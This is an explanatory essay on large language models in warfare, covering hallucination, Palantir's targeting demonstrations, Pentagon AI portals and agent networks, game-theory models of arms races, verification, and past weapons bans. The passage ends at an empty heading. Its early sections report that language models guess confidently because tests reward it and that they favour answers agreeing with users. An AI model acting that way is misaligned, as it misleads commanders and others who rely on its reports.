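# Can the Use of Large Language Models in War Be Restrained, or Must States Prepare for It?

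## Language models in military work, and the question they raise

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text, plans or computer code in reply to a written request. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best-known examples. Since 2023 armed forces, most visibly those of the United States, have been adopting LLMs. Soldiers and officials use them to summarise intelligence, draft reports and set out options for attacking a target, and press reports describe American use in the 2026 war with Iran. Governments, companies and critics disagree about how to respond. Some want to keep LLMs out of war, or at least out of decisions to use force. Others think military use is inevitable and that states should focus on rules, tests and training.

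### How an LLM produces an answer, true or false

An LLM responds to a request by computing how likely each possible next piece of text is, adding a likely one, and repeating. These pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. *Large Language Models and International Security*, a primer by Puscas from the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the example of "United Nations is an", where the most likely continuation is "international organization". The model represents each token as a list of numbers that changes with the surrounding text, which is how it distinguishes a river bank from a savings bank.

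Developers build an LLM in two stages. In pre-training, they train it to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text, most of it from public web pages. Some of these text collections contain tens of trillions of tokens. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on smaller, chosen sets of examples. People also rank its answers, and developers train a second model to imitate those rankings, then use its scores to steer the LLM towards answers that people like.

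Nothing in pre-training marks a statement as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses this to explain why pretrained models rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket open, yet get specific facts wrong. Models can learn spelling from enough text because it follows regular patterns, but they can't work out a particular battalion's strength on a particular morning this way, because that number follows no pattern. A model asked for the number will still generate a likely continuation, in the same confident prose as its other answers. Researchers call the resulting falsehoods hallucinations.

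Testing makes this worse, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests reward a right answer and give nothing for "I don't know", so models score better by guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a model has a 20 per cent chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average, while an admission of ignorance earns zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average. Human raters also encourage guessing, because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that they also prefer answers that agree with them, which is a concern when a commander already favours a plan.

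Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests how well models recall facts, on a scale from −100 to 100 that penalises wrong answers and rewards a model for abstaining when unsure. When Artificial Analysis first reported results, the best score was 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. The best score is now 44, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but no model answers more than 67 per cent of the questions correctly. A headquarters would normally give a model the relevant records instead of relying on its memory, which should help, though a model can also misread a record.

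This would matter less if the software reliably flagged answers that were likely to be wrong, but the evidence on whether it can is conflicting. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites findings that larger models estimate reasonably well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true/false questions, while *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models that systematically overestimate this likelihood. Staff officers mostly ask open questions, so the more reassuring finding applies to the kinds of questions they ask less often.

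### One request through a headquarters

Palantir, an American company that sells data software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, has published several demonstrations of an LLM being used in a military operation. AI News (2023) describes the first, from April of that year. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* covers later ones built around Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The demonstrations all follow much the same sequence.

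The demo starts with an alert. In the 2023 version, an operator watching Eastern Europe learns that military equipment has gathered in a field 30 kilometres from friendly forces, and types a question about which enemy units are in the region. In the later version, the answer is that the equipment pattern could indicate an armoured battalion. Motherboard's account of the 2023 video, reposted in Slashdot's *Palantir Demos AI To Fight Wars*, fairly describes the operator as asking the software to "guess" what the units might be.

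The operator then asks for a closer look at the site, using either new satellite imagery at a resolution of one metre or finer or video streamed from a drone. Next, the operator asks the software for three courses of action, the military term for alternative plans. It suggests an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team, and the operator sends these options to a commander for approval. Once the commander has chosen, the software analyses the battlefield for a platoon with a Stryker armoured vehicle, works out routes, looks up how many Javelin anti-tank missiles a team has, assigns jammers to the enemy's communications and summarises the plan.

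So the commander chooses among three plans that the LLM wrote, all based on an identification that the LLM proposed. If the vehicles in the field do not belong to an armoured battalion, all three plans may be unsuitable. Palantir's software offers some protection, since each answer links to the records behind it, the system logs what operators and software do, and administrators can limit which data the LLM reaches. But tired staff may not follow the links. Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war* observed that the operator in the 2023 video seems to do little more than nod along, and that the company did not explain how it would stop the models from hallucinating. The video is sales material that shows how Palantir intends the product to work, in a scenario Palantir wrote, so it cannot establish how well these protections would work in practice.

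### The older software beside it

*A military chatbot can create battle plans* points out that a separate object-detection model, not the LLM, found the enemy tank in the 2023 video. This kind of image-recognition software takes a picture and returns labels and positions for the objects in it. It can mistake a bus for a missile launcher, but it does not write explanations or propose plans.

Armed forces used such software well before they had chatbots. Palantir's Maven platform began as a way to automate object recognition in surveillance footage, according to Resilience Media's *NATO Deploys Palantir’s AI Warfighting Platform Amid Renewed Push for Interoperability*. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and radio intercepts on one screen, and lists and ranks targets. Kommersant's *Войну вписывают в единый интерфейс*, a Russian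 newspaper report on a showing in March 2026, identified Anthropic's Claude as the language model at the system's analytical core. By October, Palantir's technology chief was saying that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

At the March showing, a Palantir engineer claimed that 20 people could now do work that had taken about 2,000 intelligence analysts. Kommersant adds that nobody has independently confirmed the figure. The system's spread is better documented. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that it was in every US combatant command. NATO completed its purchase of a version in March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). That version reached full operational capability on 22 June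 2026, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026).

Image detectors and LLMs share a screen, so news that "AI" chose a target often leaves unclear which one chose it. Foreign Affairs' *Why the Military Can’t Trust AI* mentions that American troops have used "AI-enabled systems" to select Houthi targets in the Middle East, a phrase that could describe either. We can infer little about the error rate of one from the error rate of the other. Combining them also adds a risk, because an LLM can restate a detector's uncertain label as if it were certain.

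### Targeting, the law and the person who approves

Most of the demonstration shows a targeting cycle, which soldiers and contractors also call the kill chain. The cycle runs from finding and identifying a possible target, through approving and carrying out the attack, to assessing the result.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three duties on those who plan and decide attacks. Distinction requires them to aim only at combatants and military objectives, and to spare civilians who take no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A wrong answer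 about the identity of the unit in the field affects all three duties, because every later judgement relies on it.

Human control means the ability of a responsible person to understand, approve, change or stop a use of force. States disagree about how much human control they are obliged to maintain. Approval alone may provide little control because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. Researchers use the term overreliance when people follow a system's advice more than its accuracy warrants. The nodding operator in Palantir's video would be an example of both if the software were wrong.

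### Staff work, targeting advice and systems that act

Most people in uniform who use an LLM probably use it for office work. Pentagon staff reach commercial models through a portal, GenAI.mil, which had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini there at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), and ChatGPT's approval covers unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Officials have used the portal to write reports to Congress, and are rather proud of it, according to Hale (2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a chatbot that tells Army recruiters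 which waiver an applicant needs, and a tool that, by its developers' account, cut one reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

None of this work selects targets, but it has other risks. A Broadcom executive quoted by MeriTalk imagined an LLM with access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, each properly protected. If someone asked it which units would struggle over the next 60 days, its answer could be more sensitive than any document it had read. Staff can also start using the same tool for other work. Raw Story's *Explosive leak reveals shocking new use of AI in Trump's Pentagon* reports an anonymous official's account of a list of dos and don'ts that came with Gemini. One entry told staff not to use it for targeting or threat evaluation "without human validation". The sourcing is thin, but if the account is right, a written instruction is part of what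 separates office use from targeting.

A decision-support system informs or recommends a military decision that a person formally makes. Maven and the chatbot in Palantir's demonstrations are both examples. These systems cause much of the difficulty in the debate because they influence what the commander sees but don't fire weapons.

An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a series of steps with little human direction. CSIAC's *Agentic AI Strategic Adoption in the DoD* (2025), from a US defence information centre, describes agents as able to analyse data, make decisions and act with minimal human intervention. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain an LLM, since an image detector and a guidance system can be enough, and an agent may have no connection to a weapon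 at all. Current American projects mix these technologies. Argumenty i Fakty's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a Russian summary of a report by the US Government Accountability Office, lists both drone-spotting sensors for a new infantry fighting vehicle and a network of agents that would advise Marine battalions cut off from their command.

The Pentagon's Agent Network shows how hard it is to separate advice from action. Washington Technology's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) reports that when the Pentagon announced the project in January 2026, it described decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The launch statement, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, is more careful. It says that agents scan intelligence and operational systems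 and present options to commanders within seconds, but that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That description fits decision support, but a commander who receives a short list within seconds and has little time to check how it was produced has left much of the selection to the software. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official outside the programme says that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and acknowledges that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

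### What restraint can mean, and who wants it

Restraint can mean that armed forces do not use LLMs in war at all, or that they exclude LLMs from certain functions, such as nuclear command or the final choice of a target. It can also mean that they use LLMs only when certain conditions are met, for instance that a person has checked the output or that the system has passed a test. Preparation means the rules, tests, training, doctrine and oversight that a state sets up on the assumption that it or its adversaries will use LLMs.

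Those who want to prevent the military use of LLMs mostly worry about the use of force. According to Foreign Affairs, advisers from the International Committee of the Red Cross have warned that people could lose their say over who lives and who dies. The article itself warns that LLMs can make bad decisions and could trigger nuclear war. These warnings don't support a ban on every military use of LLMs, because they don't apply to uses such as a recruiter's chatbot.

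Many people argue that states should prepare for the use of LLMs in war, and some of them work for companies that sell the technology. In *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, Jensen and Tadross (2023) tested an experimental model called Hermes with officers at a Marine Corps school and concluded that planners should start using LLMs now, with training in how to question the results. Jensen taught at the school, and Tadross worked for Scale AI, the Pentagon contractor whose staff built Hermes. In the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian expects no other technology to have a bigger impact on future warfare than AI. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center urges the Pentagon to adopt AI agents faster. In *Testimony before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity*,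 Sankar (2023), the technology chief of Palantir, which supplies AI, called its "effective and ethical deployment", including that of LLMs, one of the country's most important subjects.

Others want both restraint and preparation. Anthropic put Claude into American defence software but refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, accepts that the Pentagon will buy agents but tells procurement officers to reject any vendor whose agent is hard to audit, and wants the software to log why it chose one course of action over another. These conditions would keep some products out of service and require the armed forces to train people who can read the logs.

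## Theoretical arguments on whether competing states can hold back

Many people who favour preparation start from the claim that nobody can keep AI out of war. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper by a Harvard study group, recommends safeguards because it considers military integration of AI "inevitable". Erskine and Miller (2026) use the same word in *Computer says, “war”* about AI systems that inform a government's decision to go to war.

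When applied to LLMs, the argument rests on four premises, which its supporters seldom separate. The first is that armed forces gain an advantage over rivals by working faster. The second is that LLMs are civilian products that companies sell widely. The third is that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its answers, can copy the model. The fourth is that outsiders can't easily see whether a headquarters is using an LLM.

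The argument depends on speed, because speed gives a state a reason to adopt LLMs. LLMs are widely sold and copied, so it is hard for a supplier or an exporting country to withhold them. Secrecy inside headquarters also makes mutual restraint difficult, because a state willing to give up LLMs if its rival does the same needs to know whether the rival has done so.

### How much an armed force gains from speed

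American leaders clearly believe AI gives them a military advantage. Quaranto, a peace-policy scholar at Notre Dame, recounts that in January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the United States an "AI-first" fighting force. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI systems help his forces sift vast amounts of data in seconds, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*.

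But sifting data in seconds only helps if it shortens the whole decision. Suppose a staff needs six hours to draft a plan and two to check it. An LLM that drafts the plan in a few minutes cuts the total from eight hours to about two. If officers then have to trace every claim to its source, checking might take five hours, reducing the saving to about three. A staff that skips this tracing still saves about six hours but accepts any errors it would have caught.

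The gain also depends on who uses the software, and two armies could get very different results from the same model. In an interview with Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre disputes the idea of an arms race in spending, since AI takes up only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. He describes an "adoption competition" in which the advantage goes to the organisation whose culture can absorb the technology.

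LLMs may also not be the main source of military advantage from AI. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that the most important military uses of AI rely on small systems built for one task, such as recognising targets or combining sensor data. If they are right, a state that gave up LLMs but kept its image detectors and drone guidance would lose less than talk of an AI race implies.

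Governments don't have good measurements of any of this. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a paper on AI-powered weapons, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that policymakers without better information may overestimate the technology's impact to avoid under-investing. So the premise about speed holds in a weaker form than its supporters usually give it. States believe that speed will help, and this belief is enough to make them adopt the technology. Unlike a real battlefield advantage, the belief can change if evidence contradicts it.

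### Civilian products and copied weights

LLMs are civilian products. The Indian defence institute IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications* finds that every existing military use it examines relies on a civilian company's model. Armies use these models because training a leading one takes computing power, money and engineers that only a few companies have, and by the time an army had finished its own, commercial models would have advanced. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed an agreement with seven AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. Smaller states can license models too, which the Belfer Center expects to lower the barrier for countries that could never afford to build one.

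This dependence also gives the companies some power to refuse. Google's published principles ruled out work on weapons from 2018 until February 2025. If armed forces can get the best models from only a handful of firms, those firms, or the governments that regulate them, can set conditions. Those conditions may not survive pressure from a determined customer.

Copying weakens that power. A company that sells access to a model over a network can cut off a customer, but not someone who has the weights and the computers to run them. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight. Meta's Llama is the best-known military case. Although Meta's guidelines prohibited military use, six Chinese researchers, some from the leading research academy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), used an early version of Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing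 military intelligence. Weights that a developer tries to keep secret could also be stolen, and Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* points out that software leaks easily. The Belfer Center adds that open models reach terrorist groups and militias, which no treaty between states would bind.

Still, ChatBIT is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In a survey of military AI systems, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it as a demonstration, not as something the PLA has deployed. An armed force that downloads a model gets a general-purpose text generator. It has to add its own data, connect the model to its systems and train people to use it, and the copy does not improve when the developer releases a better version. An adversary that can copy models cannot be denied LLMs altogether, but copying one does not give it a working equivalent of Maven.

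Even if governments can't recall the models, they can try to control the chips, as the United States has done since October 2022. The Biden administration also set reporting rules for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and in January 2025 it extended export controls to the weights of advanced models. Gupta and Reddie say these rules rest on the "LLM Mirage", the assumption that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into building it.

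Some of their evidence concerns LLMs. Chinese companies trained two very capable ones, DeepSeek-R1 and Hunyuan-Large, on chips that complied with the export rules, which weakens the case for restraining military LLMs by controlling chips. The rest of the evidence concerns other software. Ukraine's armed forces use models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest LLMs, on modest computers. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train a detector that finds radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. These two examples suggest that even a perfect ban on LLMs would leave a lot of dangerous AI untouched.

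*The LLM Mirage* also argues that because Washington never defined what counts as turning AI into a weapon, officials had no fixed standard to defend when industry objected. Within four months of issuing the January 2025 rules, the Commerce Department said it would rescind them, citing burdens on business and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025, the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200-class chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

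Gupta and Reddie want regulators to define weaponisation by intent and demonstrated capability, and to set export thresholds by testing what systems can do. Their definition seems too broad to help restrain use. It includes systems that give one side an asymmetric advantage in conflict, and they apply it to intelligence analysis and logistics, so much ordinary headquarters work could qualify. The testing proposal is more useful because a state can test a given system on a specific task without anyone else's agreement, though they acknowledge that developers could tune their systems to pass the tests.

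### A game between two states

Even if any state that wants an LLM can get one, it still has to decide whether to use it. A simple game shows how that decision depends on what a rival does. Two states each choose once, at the same time, whether to adopt LLMs for some military function or refrain. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with state A's first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B adopts |
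|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 3.5 − *e* |
| **A adopts** | 3.5 − *e*, 1 | 2 − *e*, 2 − *e* |

The letter *e* stands for the expected loss to a state from its own system's errors, such as a wasted missile, a strike on its own troops or an unwanted crisis. Before counting errors, a state that adopts alone gets half a point more than it would under mutual restraint, while the other state's payoff drops to 1. If both adopt, the advantages largely cancel out and both have spent money on the race.

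If the rival restrains, adopting is better than restraining when 3.5 − *e* is greater than 3, so when *e* is below 0.5. If the rival adopts, adopting is better when 2 − *e* is greater than 1, so when *e* is below 1.

| Value of *e* | Adopting when the rival restrains (restraining pays 3) | Adopting when the rival adopts (restraining pays 1) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 1.8 | Adopt, whatever the rival does |
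| 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.3 | Do what the rival does |
| 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 | Restrain, whatever the rival does |

With *e* at 0.2, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both states adopt and get 1.8, though each would get 3 if both held back. This is the basic arms-race argument. A promise to hold back isn't enough to prevent this outcome, because each state gains by breaking the promise.

With *e* at 0.7, the game is a Stag Hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual adoption are both stable once reached, so the choice depends on how much each state trusts the other to hold back. If *p* is the probability that the rival will hold back, the expected payoff is 1 + 2*p* for holding back and 2 − *e* + 1.5*p* for adopting. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is greater than 2 − 2*e*. At an *e* of 0.7, a state should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 60 per cent likely to do so. At 0.9, the threshold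 falls to 20 per cent.

When *e* is 1.2, a state is better off without the system even if its enemy has one. If only the enemy has the system, its mistakes harm the enemy itself and anyone near the target.

In writing on AI races, the choice of payoffs often determines the conclusion. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) sets a state's security equal to its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Because safety work slows capability growth, each side cuts that work to the minimum. This follows from the formula, but only because a capable system counts at full value however often it goes wrong, which amounts to setting *e* near zero. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for LLMs, treats limits on autonomous weapons as a Prisoner's Dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. In one of the weapons scenarios, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended that the state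 accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5 recommended that it accept limits, so a leader who asked an LLM for advice on this question could get either answer depending on the supplier.

### What the game leaves out

Both states in the table face the same *e* and know what it is, but real governments have to estimate it, and their estimates will differ. If state A believes *e* is 0.3 and state B believes it is 0.8, A adopts whatever B does. B would prefer mutual restraint, but it can see that A will adopt, so it adopts too. One state with a low estimate is therefore enough to make both adopt, unless the other thinks *e* is above 1. If both have underestimated and the true figure is 1.2, each ends up with 0.8, less than it would have got by staying out.

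The game also includes only harm to the state that uses the LLM. If an LLM misidentifies a building and the attack kills civilians in another country, the attacking state may lose very little, so these deaths may hardly affect *e*. Adoption can then be rational for that state even though the total harm far exceeds the military gain. Law and politics can make the state bear part of the harm through prosecutions, compensation or the loss of allies. If such penalties raised *e* from 0.2 to 0.6, they would turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a game in which restraint can hold.

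Real competition also lasts for years and involves more than two states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which applies a two-player game to superintelligence, lists both points among its simplifications, along with the yes-or-no choice and the neglect of domestic politics. Repetition generally makes restraint easier, because a state that cheats can expect retaliation later. Additional players generally make it harder, since each is another government that might put *e* below 0.5. For LLMs, the yes-or-no choice is probably the most important simplification to drop, because a state can adopt them for supply reports and refuse them for target selection, and each function has its own payoffs and its own *e*.

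### What inspectors could and could not check

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement can hold if states expect to lose by cheating. With *e* again at 0.2, a state that adopts in secret gets 3.3 if nobody notices, but 1.8 if the rival finds out and adopts too. Keeping the agreement gives it 3, so cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of discovery is above one in five. That threshold is encouragingly low, but it depends on the small gain from adopting alone. If adopting alone gave 5 − *e* instead of 3.5 − *e*, the chance of discovery would have to exceed three in five. In both cases, the rival must also be able to respond before the cheating state has used its advantage.

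Inspectors would have the best chance of verifying compliance at large data centres, which contain thousands of chips and draw a lot of power. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check what the chips are doing. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and espionage. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until engineers improve them substantially.

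These proposals are aimed at a different activity. Baker and colleagues deal with the use of thousands of chips over several months, the scale needed to train a leading model or serve it to the public. A headquarters needs far less computing power to run a finished model, and a single server can be enough for some open-weight models. Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring every running copy of a model is difficult because inspectors would first have to know where all the copies are. They suggest keeping the weights inside a closely watched data centre, but this is no longer possible for models whose developers have already published the weights.

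A published contract can show that a defence ministry has bought access to an LLM, and its terms may name permitted uses, but it does not show what officers actually ask the model to do. An army that downloads a free model may not sign a contract at all.

The best evidence of how a headquarters used its LLM would be the software's logs, which can record who made each request, what the model produced and who approved the result. But the inspected state keeps those logs and could hand over only those that make it look compliant. Complete logs would also contain its intelligence, plans and target lists, which no government would show to an enemy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, restricted access leaves doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access. Better analysis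 software both eases and worsens the problem, because it also extracts more secrets from the same data.

Daley proposes that negotiators require "filterability". Inspectors would receive proof of compliance and as little else as possible, and the inspected state could verify what they took away. Researchers have demonstrated something like this for six narrow tasks, but, as Daley admits, nobody has shown that it would work across a whole agreement against a state determined to cheat.

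Limits on military LLMs would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear missiles in one respect. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside, although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. There is no equivalent measurement for an LLM, because the same model on the same server can both summarise weather reports and rank targets.

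Fujimoto and Benz accept that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without imposing limits. For example, states might tell each other how they test military models. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which models how a state with very powerful AI could reassure a rival, treats such measures as signals. A signal is convincing only if a state that meant to cheat would lose more by sending it than an honest state would. A general statement of principles fails this test because both would lose about the same by making it. For LLMs inside headquarters, then, the premise about secrecy holds up better than the other three. Secrecy prevents states from confidently verifying a general ban, but it matters much less for any use that a state would avoid even if its rival did not.

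### Who gains from the word "inevitable"

Critics reply that the race is partly a sales pitch. Erskine and Miller argue that American technology companies have commercial reasons to help create the military AI race they say they are merely joining. In January 2024 OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses, while keeping a ban on weapons development. Google removed its own limits a year later, citing global competition for leadership in AI. Both companies have also argued that American law should let them train models on copyrighted material, which would benefit them commercially, and OpenAI has warned that the race with China is effectively over otherwise. In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung similarly accuse the Pentagon of using AI partly as publicity to seek more money.

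A seller's motive doesn't make a claim false, but the criticism also holds that predictions of a race can bring one about. In the game, this can happen only when *e* is between 0.5 and 1, because below 0.5 both sides adopt whatever anyone says, and above 1 neither does. If *e* is 0.7, for example, a state holds back as long as it thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to do the same. If enough speeches about unstoppable adoption lowered that estimate to 50 per cent, the state would adopt, as the speeches predicted. So the criticism is strong if governments think the errors are moderately serious, and weak if they think the errors are trivial.

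Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds (2024), in *Large Language Models Are What We Make of Them*, argue that the people who choose a model's training data, instructions and place in an organisation shape how it behaves. Jensen and colleagues favour military use. But if officials can decide how a headquarters uses an LLM, they can also exclude it from some tasks.

Supporters of adoption have a good argument against the simplest form of restraint, because one country's abstention does not bind its enemy. In the game, a state that restrains itself while its rival adopts gets a payoff of 1, and it would have done better to adopt if *e* is below 1. Showing that a contractor profits from the rival's adoption doesn't change that payoff. Erskine and Miller seem to recognize the strength of this argument. Although they criticize the companies, they still expect AI to enter decisions about war, partly because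 states think they must match their adversaries.

### From some uses to every use

Pentagon staff already rely on LLMs for office work, but that doesn't make every military use inevitable. The argument for inevitability would have to hold for each function separately, and the consequences of error differ enormously between functions. A chatbot that gives a recruiter the wrong waiver causes some annoyance, while an LLM with authority to respond to a nuclear attack could cause a catastrophe if it wrongly concluded that one had begun.

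Governments already treat the nuclear case differently. Erskine and Miller find very little support anywhere for letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep that decision under human control, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in November 2024. In the game, such a pledge might last without inspectors because, if both sides put *e* far above 1, neither wants to automate the decision even if the other does.

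*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is less confident. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to help ensure it could retaliate if a first strike killed its leaders, and automation might still appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. A government that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war has more to gain from automatic retaliation than the payoffs above allow, and might accept a very high *e* to get it. Russia, which inherited the Soviet arsenal, joined neither the 2022 pledge nor the 2024 agreement. The pledges also do not prohibit using an LLM to summarise the warning data that a president reads before deciding.

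A state can reasonably expect wide military adoption of language models and still seek limits on particular functions. Hill and Gerras (2024), writing for the US Army War College, call the rise of military AI inevitable and in the same article urge the United States to pursue arms control. Advice on targets is the difficult case, because errors there do far more harm than errors in recruiting and far less than errors in nuclear launch decisions. Commanders will want the system whatever the enemy does if they expect few mistakes, but will want to wait if they expect many. Which expectation is right depends on how often the models are wrong and how often people catch the mistakes, and neither can be worked out from theory.

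## Earlier weapons bans and the current negotiations compared

States have often tried to give up a weapon, or one way of using it. Some of these agreements lasted for decades, and others collapsed in the next major war. At the final session of the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, a delegate from Bangladesh said that "arms control is rarely an act of goodwill. It is a calculation of security", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The five cases below fit that description fairly well, and several of the agreements failed because states' security calculations changed.

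### Five earlier attempts

| Weapon and main rules | Military value | How visible a breach was | Who stayed out | How well the rule held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from the air (Hague declarations, 1899 and 1907) | Slight in 1899, very great by 1940 | Obvious to everyone | Britain in 1899; France, Germany, Japan and Russia in 1907 | Collapsed |
| Chemical weapons (Geneva Protocol, 1925; Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993) | Moderate, since masks and wind limit the effect | High, though users often denied it | The United States until 1975 (Protocol); Egypt, Israel and North Korea, among others (Convention) | Fairly well, with serious breaches |
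| Blinding lasers (CCW protocol, 1995) | Low | Fairly high, since doctors can recognise the injuries | Dozens of states, but no permanent member of the UN Security Council | Well, with no confirmed use in battle |
| Anti-personnel mines (Ottawa Convention, 1997) | Moderate, higher for states that fear invasion | High, since mines stay in the ground | China, India, Russia and the United States, among others | Well among members until 2025, when five gave notice to leave |
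| Nuclear weapons (Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968; American treaties with Moscow from 1972) | Very great | High for tests, silos and submarines | India, Israel and Pakistan; North Korea left | Slowed the spread and cut numbers, now weakening |

Delegates at The Hague in 1899 gave up little when they agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, because balloons drifted with the wind and hit almost nothing. By the time a second conference renewed the ban in 1907, aeroplanes had flown, and four great powers declined to sign. Later attempts to protect cities were also difficult because factories and docks stood among houses. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit central London, probably by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the following night, and two weeks later Germany was attacking London deliberately. Although everyone could see the bombs fall, nobody could be sure whether the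 first ones were an error or a new policy.

The ban on poison gas worked better. The 1925 Protocol prohibited its use but let states keep stocks, and many of them reserved the right to retaliate with gas. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the United States all held large stocks but did not use them on each other's troops. But Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s, Japan used gas in China, and Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish villagers. These victims had little or no gas of their own. Fear of retaliation therefore seems to explain much of the restraint, and the rule gave the least protection to those who could not retaliate and so needed it most. The rule's simplicity also helped. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that two enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking to each other, whereas "some gas" would require them to agree on how much,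 where and against whom.

Blinding lasers were the easiest case. The 1995 protocol bans only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept their laser rangefinders and target markers. The United States had been developing a blinding weapon and dropped it the same year. Few officers thought the ban had taken away anything important.

Campaigners and friendly governments negotiated the mine treaty outside the CCW because they could not get a full ban inside it. They did the same with cluster munitions in 2008. Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) still described both weapons as practically outlawed worldwide. In 2025, however, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across much of Ukraine. By then, though,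 the treaty's members had destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines.

Nuclear arms control is the best evidence that states can limit a weapon they consider vital. The number of warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. Washington and Moscow could agree on cuts because each could count most of the other's missiles, and the treaties' caps left both sides with enough to deter an attack. But this record is getting worse. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes.

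### How LLMs compare

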